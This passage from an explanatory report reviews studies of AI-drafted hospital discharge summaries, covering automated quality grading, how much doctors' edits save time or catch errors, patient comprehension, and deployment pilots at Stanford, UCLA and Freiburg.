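The same approach works on summaries written by doctors, which hospitals also need to monitor to know whether AI drafts are an improvement. Clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital in England spent four years grading about 47 discharge summaries a month, taking over eight minutes on each. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, used 1,876 of these summaries to train and test Llama 4, an open model from Meta. The model learned to predict whether a clinician would call three sections "perfect": actions for the GP, medication changes, and advice for patients and carers. It then graded 107,000 summaries in about 14 minutes.

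The predictions matched the clinicians' grades in 93% of cases for GP actions, 92% for patient advice and 85% for medication changes. For medication changes, by one measure, the model ranked a perfect entry above a flawed one only 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Its other scores for that section were better and are hard to reconcile with this one, so its real ability there is unclear. This matters because medication mistakes are among the most likely to harm patients.

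A larger sample helps most with tracking trends. If 70% of all summaries are perfect, the share in a monthly sample of 47 will often be off by up to 13 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 summaries, the margin shrinks to about three points. An apparent fall in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared when Hudson and colleagues used the larger sample. A hospital relying on the smaller one might have wasted months trying to explain the fall.

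This model grades only the text of the summary, without the patient's record. "Furosemide increased to 80 mg daily because of fluid retention" is clear, complete and useful, and could well earn a "perfect" even though the dose was later cut. The grades therefore measure how well doctors write, and they could rise after a hospital switched to AI drafts without any improvement in accuracy. The model was trained on summaries written between 2017 and 2021, so its grades for AI text might not match a clinician's. Hudson and colleagues recommend that clinicians keep grading some summaries by hand to check that the model's grades still match their own.

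## Experiments in which doctors edit AI drafts and patients read them

When a hospital uses these tools as intended, a doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft before the GP receives it, so the errors that can harm a patient are the ones still in the signed summary. The London approval rate of 92%, however, is for unedited drafts, which Imperial College London designed for clinicians to edit.

The number of errors that reach the GP depends on both the model and the doctor:

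errors in the signed summary = errors in the draft − errors the doctor corrects + errors the doctor adds

In the San Francisco study of hospital stays, AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors and doctors' narratives 1.82. A reviewing doctor who added no new errors would have to correct 37% of the AI's errors to match the doctors' narratives, and 51% of its omissions to match them on omissions alone. Correcting a larger share would leave fewer errors than the doctors' narratives had, but a doctor who signs without reading passes on every error. Several research teams have run experiments on this editing step.

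### How much time editing saves

In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 21 doctors in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital either to edit AI drafts or to write without AI. Four dropped out for lack of time before they knew their group, which left eight editing and nine writing. Each doctor produced a discharge summary and then a referral letter for six invented patients, with conditions such as cataract, glaucoma and a detached retina.

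The tool, CocktailAI, used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to extract facts from the record and put them into a template. The doctors without AI used a template with the same structure, which is a strength of the trial because it separates the AI's effect from the template's.

Doctors who edited drafts finished each summary 59 seconds sooner on average, about 13% less than the roughly seven and a half minutes it otherwise took. The 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost, so the difference was not statistically significant. For the referral letters, the editing group took 53 seconds longer than the other group, which took just under three minutes, but that difference wasn't significant either. Taken at face value, these results mean that a doctor who wrote both documents would save about six seconds per patient by editing drafts.

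Takayama and colleagues also ran an analysis that treated all 102 summaries as independent, and in that analysis the 59-second saving was barely statistically significant. Their main analysis is more trustworthy because it accounts for some doctors writing faster than others.

The researchers suspect that referral letters took longer because doctors like to phrase them in their own way, and a rigid template gave them more to rewrite. The fixed order of the tasks may also have contributed. Doctors who had just edited a draft summary may have known the case less well than those who had written one by hand, and so needed more time to write the referral.

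Emergency doctors in Seoul appeared to save much more time. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six of them wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a shuffled order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds. Editing typically saved 24 seconds when emergency doctors had managed the patient alone and 48.5 seconds when they had consulted several specialties.

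Some of this saving probably came from practice. The AI session always came second, so the doctors had already read every case that day, and shuffling the cases would not make them forget. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and could have measured the effect by having half of the doctors start with the AI drafts.

The two results are compatible in seconds but far apart as percentages. The typical saving in Seoul was 35 seconds, which is well within the Kyoto interval. The Seoul medians suggest a 54% cut in time, but a cut that large would have saved the Kyoto doctors four minutes per summary, which is outside the Kyoto interval. A one-minute note is presumably mostly typing, which a draft eliminates. A longer summary requires more reading and more decisions about what matters, and a doctor who checks a draft properly still has to do both. Summarizing Mrs Hale's 16-day stay would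 involve far more of this work than either experiment did, so the Seoul percentage is a poor guide to the time her doctor would save.

### Whether editing makes a draft better

Both teams had blinded doctors rate three versions of each document: one that a doctor wrote alone, the unedited AI draft, and the draft after a doctor had edited it.

| Average rating | Doctor alone | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
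|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto summaries, overall quality (0 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Seoul notes, completeness (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Seoul notes, correctness (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Seoul notes, conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Seoul notes, clinical utility (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

In the Kyoto trial, editing raised the drafts' score by 1.8 points, which moved them from the lowest of the three versions to the highest. The edited drafts also scored highest in nearly all of the six domains, which included accuracy, conciseness and hallucinations. The unedited drafts scored lowest in most domains, but about the same as the doctors' own summaries for potential harm.

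The advantage of edited drafts over doctors' own work is less certain. In the main analysis, it was 0.84 points for summaries, with a confidence interval from −0.24 to 1.91, which includes zero. For referral letters, it was 1.17 points and statistically significant.

The raters also had some stake in the result. All five were co-authors, their department had helped develop CocktailAI, and two of them had written the invented patient records. Only one rater judged each case, so the study couldn't measure whether raters agreed with each other. Blinding should have limited any favouritism, but the raters could often guess which of the three groups a summary came from. They were right for 76% of the doctors' summaries and 60% of the edited drafts, compared with about a third expected by chance.

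In Seoul, editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. For patients who had seen another specialist, raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited ones.

The most likely reason for the difference between the two hospitals is the quality of the drafts. The Seoul team further trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on medical text and then on 592 cases from its own emergency department. Doctors chose which parts of the record the model received, leaving out those they considered unreliable. The drafts scored higher than the doctors' handwritten notes for completeness and correctness, so the doctors had little to fix and could mostly trim. Kyoto's drafts came from a small general-purpose model and scored nearly a point below the doctors' own summaries, so doctors who edited carefully had much more to correct.

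The scoring also differed. Deleting a sentence makes a note shorter but less complete. The Seoul raters scored conciseness and completeness separately, so the trade-off was visible in their results. The Kyoto raters gave one overall mark and could have counted the same deletion as an improvement.

Trimming doesn't explain why correctness fell, since a shorter note can still be entirely correct. Doctors may have introduced some mistakes, but the drop was only 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and the raters agreed poorly about correctness (an intraclass correlation of 0.39). The raters also saw each unedited draft six times, once alongside each doctor's notes, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing of each case, the edited and unedited versions no longer differed significantly in completeness or correctness. The Seoul result is therefore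 weak evidence that editing makes drafts worse, but it shows that editing a good draft can add very little.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. A doctor writing Mrs Hale's summary from scratch has to find out her furosemide dose, but a doctor given a draft containing "Continue furosemide 80 mg daily" only has to decide whether that looks right. It does, because 80 mg is an ordinary dose and she took it for a week.

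The Seoul doctors relied on the AI drafts. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, their edited notes scored 0.83 for overlap with the drafts and 0.69 for overlap with the notes they had written themselves for the same patients. One of the six doctors rewrote the drafts more heavily. An audit of the 50 drafts found only one with an invented statement, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors removed the statement, and the least experienced left it in. This fits the idea that junior doctors are more likely to trust a draft, but one doctor's handling of one error can't establish it.

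In an experiment at NYU Langone Health, Small and colleagues gave ten residents (doctors in specialist training) ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each of two hospital courses, without saying who had written them. A clinician had written one during the patient's stay, and an AI tool had written the other. Across 100 admissions, the residents changed an average of 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the clinicians'. The percentage is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version.

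Eight attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing the source. They judged the versions that began as AI drafts to be more complete. They saw no difference in how free the versions were of invented or wrong statements in 129 of 200 comparisons. On this measure, they favoured the version a clinician had originally written in 52 comparisons and the one that began as an AI draft in 19. They thought the clinician's version was only slightly better in 43 of those 52, so most of the extra errors were probably minor. They attributed many of these extra errors to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order.

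The residents therefore changed less of the AI's text, and more mistakes remained in it. Automation bias would produce this result, and Small and colleagues list it as a possible cause, along with the prompt, the way the tool processed the notes and the study's design. They describe the result as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried doctors to make more errors than they do now.

The experiment doesn't settle whether automation bias was responsible. The residents did not know which texts AI had written, although they may have recognised the style, so if they trusted a text too much, it was more likely because it was fluent than because it came from AI. The attending physicians also never rated the unedited versions, so the AI drafts may have started with more errors. If the AI's text started with four errors and the clinician's with two, and the residents caught half in each,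 the AI's version would end up with two errors and the clinician's with one, even though the residents had checked both equally well. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to count the errors before and after editing, or give different doctors the same draft and tell only some of them that AI wrote it.

The drafts came from 2023 models and from the summary-of-summaries process that Epic has since abandoned, so a repeat of the experiment today would probably begin with fewer errors. It is less clear that doctors would catch a larger share of them, because it is hard to read a draft with much suspicion after signing 50 good ones in a row. The three-minute limit also made the task harder than necessary, as Small and colleagues acknowledge. The residents had never met the patients, but they had no ward duties while they worked.

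### Which errors doctors catch

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint on a trial in a children's emergency department, comes closer to measuring what doctors miss. Researchers randomised 153 children who were going home into two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from standard templates. An open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the other group's documents, and clinicians reviewed them. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

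| Type of error in the AI drafts | Errors | Corrected by clinicians | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions that the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

If clinicians were equally good at catching both kinds of error, a gap this wide would occur in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The difference is too large to dismiss, although the calculation treats the 44 errors as independent and several may have come from the same document or clinician.

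This is probably because an invented event clashes with what the doctor remembers. A doctor who examined a child that afternoon knows there was no X-ray. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss. Suppose a doctor listened to a child's chest and wrote "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, and the model turned this into "bowel sounds normal". The phrase is common in medical notes, so it wouldn't look out of place, but the child's GP wouldn't know that anyone had listened to the chest.

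This kind of error may be easier to prevent than to catch. The software could leave ambiguous abbreviations as they are, or expand only those on a list the hospital has approved.

Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. But 58 AI-drafted documents, like Stony Brook's 60 stays, are too few to rule out serious errors in up to about 5% of cases. Children sent home from an emergency department also tend to have short records and take few drugs, so the same kinds of mistake could do more harm in the summary of an 81-year-old with heart failure.

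*CARE* (2026) describes software that flags source sentences that may be missing from a summary and statements in the summary that may be hallucinations. In a test, three clinicians each reviewed AI summaries of 25 documents, some with the flags and some without. They read the source, marked important sentences missing from the summary and edited the summary.

Without flags, the clinicians found 50% of the true omissions. Individually, they found 70%, 63% and 20%, so the result depended heavily on the reviewer. With flags, the figure rose to 79%, but that includes omissions the software flagged but the clinician did not mark. The clinicians marked only about half of the flagged sentences. Some of the rest may have been false alarms, and a doctor who sees many of those may start to ignore the flags.

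If doctors in San Francisco had caught 50% of the AI's omissions, the signed narratives would have had an average of about 0.87 omissions, compared with 0.86 in the narratives that doctors wrote themselves. That would have roughly cancelled out the AI's disadvantage. The documents and models differed, so the close match is a coincidence. But if a hospital's reviewers caught only 20% of omissions, as one clinician did, its summaries would have many more omissions than before it used AI.

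The flags did not make the clinicians reliable at removing hallucinations either. With the flags, they removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences, whereas doctors in the paediatric trial removed 82% of unsupported additions. The clinicians in the *CARE* experiment had never met the patients, which may explain the difference. If so, a doctor who takes over Mrs Hale's care two days before she leaves hospital will catch fewer hallucinations than one who has treated her from the start.

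### Whether patients understand more

In the paediatric trial, the researchers mainly tested how well families understood the discharge information, by checking at follow-up whether the family's account agreed with the record. The difference between the groups was −0.01 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10), so AI drafting had no detectable effect on understanding.

Another experiment found a large improvement in comprehension. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite four discharge summaries in plain language, one each for heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Adults read two originals and two rewrites, assigned at random. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, their scores on four multiple-choice questions were 1.2 points higher for the rewrites. If each question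 was worth one point, the gain was 30 percentage points.

The two results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Kumar's team replaced medical jargon with everyday words. The paediatric team changed who wrote the first version of a document, and both versions may have been about equally easy to read. The families had also just been through the visit and had presumably talked to a doctor or nurse. Kumar's participants were reading about a stranger and had only the text, so they depended more on it.

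Timing may also have mattered. Kumar's participants answered questions after reading each summary, but the families answered at follow-up, by which time they may have forgotten what they had understood in the hospital.

Kumar's result probably overstates what a hospital would achieve. Readers saw only four translations, which were some of GPT-4's best work because the team had selected the prompts that produced the most readable and comprehensive ones. Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. Black and Hispanic participants and people with less health knowledge gained the most from the plain-language versions, so the dropouts' absence could have made the average benefit look smaller than it was. But people who gave up on the task might have struggled with any written version.

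Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) found a more modest gain with a harder test. They had GPT-4 turn three discharge letters into letters for patients, and gave both versions to standardised patients, people who play the part of a patient. The researchers then rated how fully each person's answers covered a list of safety-related points, such as medication changes, warning symptoms and appointments. HealthManagement's *AI Patient Letters Improve Discharge Understanding* gives these results:

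| Points fully reported | Standard letter | GPT-4 patient letter |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up tasks | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |

The readers did best where the letters gave exact instructions. The standard letters listed drugs in a condensed table, while GPT-4's letters explained each drug's purpose and any change in ordinary sentences. Warning signs and the prevention of complications were hard to understand in both versions. Even with GPT-4's letters, participants left nearly a quarter of the points out of their answers, although they could look back at the text.

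The comparison also favored GPT-4 because the researchers started with 72 points and dropped five that the patient letters did not contain. Counting those five as unreported would have lowered the overall figure for the patient letters from 45.7% to about 42.5%. Their advantage over the standard letters would then have been about four percentage points rather than seven, assuming that readers of the standard letters would have reported the five points as often as the others.

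The paediatric trial could easily have missed a gain of four or seven points. The size of the interval suggests that its measure of understanding ran from 0 to 1. If so, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 10. A gain as large as Kumar's would have shown up. The researchers also analysed only 117 of the 153 children they had randomised, and the missing families may have been the ones who understood least.

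Plain language makes the doctor's review more important. If Mrs Hale's dose should be 40 mg but her letter says "Take 80 mg of furosemide every morning to clear extra fluid", she will understand it and probably take that dose. A confusing letter might have led her to ask the pharmacist.

### Why an edit count cannot prove that review works

Hospitals can easily record how often and how heavily doctors edit AI drafts, because the software stores both versions. But frequent editing does not prove that doctors are checking the drafts carefully. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 48 of 58 drafts (83%), yet 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviation expansions remained when they had finished.

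The amount of editing has little to do with how important the edits are. Correcting Mrs Hale's dose from 80 mg to 40 mg changes one character, or 0.05% of a hospital course of about 2,000 characters, the typical length of the NYU drafts.

Suppose two doctors review her draft. Dr Reed rewrites a third of it to suit her own style but leaves the wrong dose, the invented heart clinic appointment and the missing lung nodule. Dr Osei corrects one digit in the dose, deletes the appointment and adds a sentence about the nodule. Dr Reed would seem more thorough if we counted edits, but only Dr Osei has made the summary safe.

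Deletions are just as hard to interpret. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) describes a way to improve models using clinicians' edits to hospital courses. Its instructions treat many details that appear only in the AI's version as clinically valid, so a clinician's deletion does not count as proof that a detail was wrong. Where the two versions conflict, the clinician's wording replaces the model's. The instructions also cover differences in certainty, such as when a draft says a patient had sepsis but the clinician wrote that doctors had treated the patient for possible sepsis. That edit is only a few words long, but it changes the diagnosis that the GP will see for years.

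An unedited draft is also hard to judge, because it may have been perfect or the doctor may have signed it unread. Likewise, if editing falls from 30% of the text to 10% in a year, the model may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. Small and colleagues took the smaller amount of editing at NYU as a sign that the AI's drafts were closer to their quality standard. The attending physicians' ratings support that interpretation for completeness but contradict it for accuracy.

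Testing whether review works requires knowing which errors were in the draft. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited draft with the final record, as the paediatric researchers did. An auditor would list the draft's errors, including omissions, before seeing what the doctor changed, then check which of them remained in the signed summary and whether the doctor had added any. Results would have to be reported separately for each kind of error. In the paediatric trial, clinicians corrected 24 of the 44 errors overall (55%), but they did badly with abbreviations, which the overall figure doesn't show.

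Serious errors are rare, so an audit of real summaries finds few of them unless it is very large. Hospitals could supplement it with practice cases containing deliberate mistakes. They might give 50 doctors Mrs Hale's record, a draft with the wrong dose, the invented appointment and no mention of the nodule, and the time they normally spend on a summary. If 45 doctors corrected the dose but only 20 added the nodule, the hospital would know it needed a better safeguard against omissions.

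## What happened when hospitals put the tools to use

Experiments with old records or invented patients can't show whether doctors on a busy ward will use a tool or whether it makes their day easier. Researchers at Stanford, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Freiburg in Germany have studied AI tools during ordinary care. Only Stanford's tool drafted accounts of hospital stays.

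| | Stanford | UCLA | Freiburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI wrote | Draft hospital courses | Summaries of outpatients' charts | Suggested sentences for outpatient discharge letters |
| Participants | 11 hospitalists | 284 outpatient clinicians | 27 junior eye doctors |
| Period | 10 weeks in 2025 | 90 days in 2026 | A year from January 2024 |
| Comparison | The same unit before the pilot | Clinicians randomly assigned to go without the tool | Doctors who chose not to use the tool |

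### Stanford's pilot

The 11 hospitalists worked on a 24-bed general medicine unit in Redwood City, California. Each morning they received drafts from MedAgentBrief, the stepwise tool that wrote a new hospital course for every patient overnight. During the pilot, 384 patients went home, and the doctors used AI text in 219 of their discharge summaries (57%). The doctors were free to ignore the drafts, so this is a reasonable sign that they found the tool useful. The researchers published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026.

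The doctors also gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts, thought one was likely to cause moderate harm, and thought none was likely to cause severe harm. That leaves 11 with potential for mild harm, although Stanford University gives that number as 21, which would bring the total to 110. The draft rated "moderate" was the misleading one about antibiotics, and independent reviewers later decided it posed no risk.

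The tool may have been somewhat less safe than these ratings suggest. Doctors commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so the ratings may underrepresent drafts that were rejected for their faults. Doctors could also report only the errors they noticed. Even if the ratings were perfect, finding no severe risk in 100 drafts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

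Many of the omissions had simple causes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Some events happened after the tool had written its overnight draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes. A hospital could fix both by running the tool later and giving it more data. In other cases the model was given the information but did not identify it as important, which is harder to fix.

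The researchers played down the omissions. In a passage quoted in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, they wrote that doctors could identify the omissions during review and that these "did not alter immediate management decisions". The first point is partly circular, because doctors could report only the omissions they had noticed. The second is a low standard for a discharge summary. Leaving out Mrs Hale's lung nodule would not change her immediate management either, but she could miss the scan she needs in three months.

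The researchers used EHR logs to measure how long doctors spent on each summary. Of the seven doctors with earlier data for comparison, five became faster and two slower. The largest saving was 2.9 minutes, from a median of 10.7 minutes to 7.8, and it was not statistically significant. TechTarget calls 2.9 minutes the average, but Stanford University describes three minutes as the best case. The doctors did not generally finish summaries sooner after discharge.

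Doctors believed they had saved much more time. About two-thirds thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary. Even the doctor with the largest measured saving had typically needed only 10.7 minutes before the pilot. The logs may have missed part of the work, though. If they covered only time spent in the summary itself, they left out time spent reading the chart beforehand, which a good draft could shorten, and time spent reading the draft, which arrived by e-mail. The true saving could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one, but 15 minutes on a typical summary is hard to believe.

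The survey results were more encouraging. Ten doctors answered questions about work exhaustion before and after the pilot. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, below the usual cutoff of 1.33 for clinically significant burnout, although two of the ten became more exhausted.

The researchers attribute the improvement to "cognitive offloading", meaning that refining a structured draft is less tiring than starting with a blank page. Their measure of mental workload only weakly supports this explanation. The average fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, but the drop was not statistically significant, and three of the ten doctors reported a higher load. With so few doctors, though, the study could easily have missed a real reduction.

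Without a control group, the researchers could not tell how much of the fall in exhaustion was due to the tool. The doctors may have had a hard spring and an easier late summer, or enjoyed having researchers take an interest in their paperwork. NYU Langone is planning a better test of its own hospital course tool, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. NYU Langone will randomly switch the tool on for some clinicians and not others, then compare the quality of their notes and the time they spend on them.

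April Liang, a hospitalist and co-author of the Stanford study, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the admission but needed to be passed on to the primary care team. "I didn't save too much time," she said. Mrs Hale's doctor, who met her two days before she left, might have a similar experience. But the pilot's patients were less ill than many inpatients, so its averages are a poor guide to summaries of long, complicated stays.

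### UCLA's trial of outpatient chart summaries

The UCLA tool was Epic's outpatient chart summariser, which condenses a patient's record for a clinician but does not write discharge summaries. The trial is still useful here because it was large and randomised, and measured workload, burnout and time together.

According to the trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, the researchers chose self-reported task load as the main outcome. They also balanced the groups for task load and time spent reviewing charts before the trial. Chin, Zhu and colleagues posted the results as a preprint on medRxiv in August 2026, and Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) summarises them:

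| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Task load (400-point scale) | 27.4 points lower |
| Overall burnout (4-point scale) | 0.20 points lower |
| Work exhaustion (4-point scale) | 0.24 points lower |
| Time per charting encounter | 1.2 seconds less |
| Clinicians using the tool, first to third month | 88.7% to 66.2% |
| Share of summaries they interacted with, first to third month | 21.5% to 10.5% |

A clinician who saw 20 patients a day would save 24 seconds. Clinicians also disliked the tool, giving it a Net Promoter Score (the percentage of users who would enthusiastically recommend a product minus the percentage of critics) of −22. More than half (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. Even so, two-thirds of the clinicians were using it in the third month.

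The reduction in task load is puzzling because clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries the software generated. With about 142 clinicians in the AI group, that is roughly 75 summaries each in 90 days. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, describes an earlier trial of two AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. The scribes lowered doctors' scores on a physician task load scale by 31.7 and 39.9 points. It would be surprising if summaries that clinicians usually ignored gave nearly as much relief as software that drafts their notes.

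One possible explanation is that the clinicians knew which group they were in, so those with the tool may have expected to feel better and those without it may have felt left out. But the low recommendation score makes simple enthusiasm less likely. Clinicians may instead have opened the summaries only for their most daunting charts, where a little help matters a lot. The results in Yesil Science's account are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

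### Freiburg's trial of suggested sentences

At Freiburg's outpatient eye clinic, the AI suggested text as doctors typed the conclusion of a discharge letter, which covers the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. They could accept a suggestion word by word or as a whole sentence, or keep typing to override it. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15,615 letters by 27 junior doctors.

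The 11 doctors who kept using the tool went from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute, while the other 16 went from 41.8 to 44.4. On a 100-word conclusion, the first group saved about 23 seconds and the second about eight, so the tool appeared to save about 15 seconds. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, although the paper gives the p-value as 0.045 in the text and 0.004 in a table.

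A doctor who writes more words per minute doesn't necessarily finish sooner. Accepting a long suggestion adds a whole sentence with little typing, even if the doctor would have settled for five words. Heilmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't directly show that doctors spent less time per letter. The timer also stopped when a doctor left the text editor to look at another part of the record, so time spent checking a suggestion against the patient's results didn't count.

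The doctors also chose their own groups. Of the 24 who tried the tool, 13 stopped using it after initial trials, and the researchers counted them as controls. The study therefore compared doctors who liked the tool with a group who mostly didn't. Those who kept using it had a more favourable view of AI and had started out slightly slower, which left them more room to improve. Even they accepted only 30.9% of its suggestions on average, and individual rates ranged from almost zero to 100%.

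Senior doctors checked every letter and returned it if it needed changes. The average number of checks per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among doctors using the tool and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others, and the difference between these changes was not statistically significant. The tool does not seem to have created much extra work for the senior doctors. But they may approve a letter without noticing a mistake, so the number of checks is a weak measure of accuracy.

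### What the pooled studies add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to give a more precise estimate than any one of them could. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, found 23 studies of AI tools that write clinical text. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD):

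SMD = difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around the average. When clinicians edited AI drafts, the pooled SMD for documentation time was −0.72 (95% confidence interval −0.99 to −0.45). If the standard deviation for the time doctors took to write a summary were four minutes, this would be a saving of about three minutes. For workload and burnout, the SMD was −0.71.

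These effects are respectable, but most come from a different kind of tool. Of the 23 studies, 19 involved speech recognition and only two concerned discharge summaries. One of those two compared eight reports from a psychiatric clinic, two of them written by AI. A scribe can save a doctor from typing up a conversation that has just ended, whereas a discharge summary requires somebody to reconcile weeks of notes. Zhao and colleagues also rated the studies' quality as generally low. None was a conventional randomised trial, and nearly half had no concurrent control group.

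More recent reviews suggest smaller time savings, even from scribes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports a standardised mean difference of −0.24 for documentation time, with a confidence interval from −1.10 to 0.61, so the evidence is compatible with either a large saving or a considerable increase. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* cites a randomised trial in which a scribe cut note-writing time by about 9.5% but made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct.

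### Why the results differ

Clinicians have to write discharge summaries with or without AI, so a draft can replace some of that work. A chart summary is one more thing for them to read, and it saves time only if they trust it enough to read less of the chart. This probably explains much of why Stanford's drafts were welcomed while use of UCLA's chart summaries fell.

Hartford's health system had a similar experience when it tried chart summaries in hospital and outpatient care. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026) contains notes on a talk about the trial at Epic's annual users' meeting. The hospital teams were delighted because a draft hospital course was exactly what they wanted. Outpatient use dropped quickly, and Hartford shelved the outpatient version. Clinicians found the outpatient summaries incomplete and less relevant rather than wrong. One summary mentioned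 a patient's weight loss, but the tool had no access to the scan that showed a lung mass.

These are one physician's brief notes on a presentation, without figures, but other scores are consistent with them. At Inova Health System, 22 hospital clinicians gave Epic's inpatient summariser a Net Promoter Score of +58, compared with −22 for the outpatient tool at UCLA. The Inova clinicians were helping to validate the tool and may have been keener than most, but that alone probably doesn't explain an 80-point gap.

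Reported error rates depend on how researchers count errors as well as on what they study. Doctors in the Stanford pilot reported hallucinations in 2% of drafts. ChatEHR, another Stanford tool, lets staff ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, estimated that its summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. If the hallucinations were spread at random, about half of those summaries would contain at least one.

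The two tools did different jobs, and ChatEHR could draw on several years of records. But the difference in checking probably explains part of the gap, because the ChatEHR researchers audited every fact, whereas a doctor trying to send a patient home reports only what looks wrong.

### Responsibility for the signed summary

The rule that a doctor must approve the text is older than AI. Freiburg's senior doctors already had to approve every letter a junior doctor wrote, and Stanford's hospitalists decided what went into their own summaries. AI changes what doctors are approving, because they know which parts of the record they read when they write a summary themselves but may not know what the software received when they sign its draft.

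If the model never receives Mrs Hale's CT report, her doctor will be responsible for a summary that omits the nodule, despite having no say in how the tool selects its sources. Heilmeyer and colleagues note that the rules on legal responsibility for AI-assisted documents are still evolving. In the meantime, hospitals can at least tell doctors what each tool leaves out. A notice on the draft such as "Written at midnight from signed notes; does not include scan reports or today's results" would probably help more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

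Training can also help. Stanford asks ChatEHR users to watch a video that explains the tool's main features and stresses that they must verify its output before basing decisions on it. William Small, who led the NYU Langone experiment on editing drafts, advises hospitals to define what a good note is before they adopt a tool. Otherwise, each doctor will edit to their own standard, and the hospital will have no fixed standard for judging the drafts.

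### Control over updates

Stanford stopped using MedAgentBrief in April 2026, about six months after the pilot ended, because its EHR supplier was about to introduce a similar tool. The pilot's safety ratings do not apply to the replacement, which may use a different model, prompt and selection of notes. François Grolleau, the study's corresponding author, told Stanford University that the team planned to develop a system for evaluating suppliers' tools.

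A tool can change without changing its name when its developer moves it to a newer model or rewords the prompt. The revised prompt for the mock GP consultations reduced major omissions, but another revision could increase them without anyone on the ward noticing.

Shah and colleagues report that, for each automated task, Stanford keeps a set of patient records with answers that clinicians have agreed on. Staff rerun the task on these records whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model. They also periodically re-extract some of the same patients' data to catch faults in the software that feeds records to the model. Such faults matter because even a good model will omit facts if a change in the EHR cuts off one type of note.

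A hospital that buys a finished tool has less control. Epic keeps its prompt secret, for instance, so a hospital may not be able to see what an update has changed. It can still run its own test set before and after each update if the supplier announces updates in advance. Hospitals would benefit from a contract that requires this notice and gives them the right to go back to the previous version.

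### Monitoring errors after launch

Most pilots rely on doctors to report errors, and most doctors don't report on most documents:

| Tool | Documents | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBrief, Stanford | 384 discharges | 100 (26%) |
| Inpatient chart summaries, Stanford | 783 summaries | 124 (16%) |
| AI scribe in outpatient clinics | 7,545 notes | 356 (4.7%) |

The second row comes from *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, which describes software that sorts clinicians' comments by topic and sentiment. The third comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot with 31 physicians.

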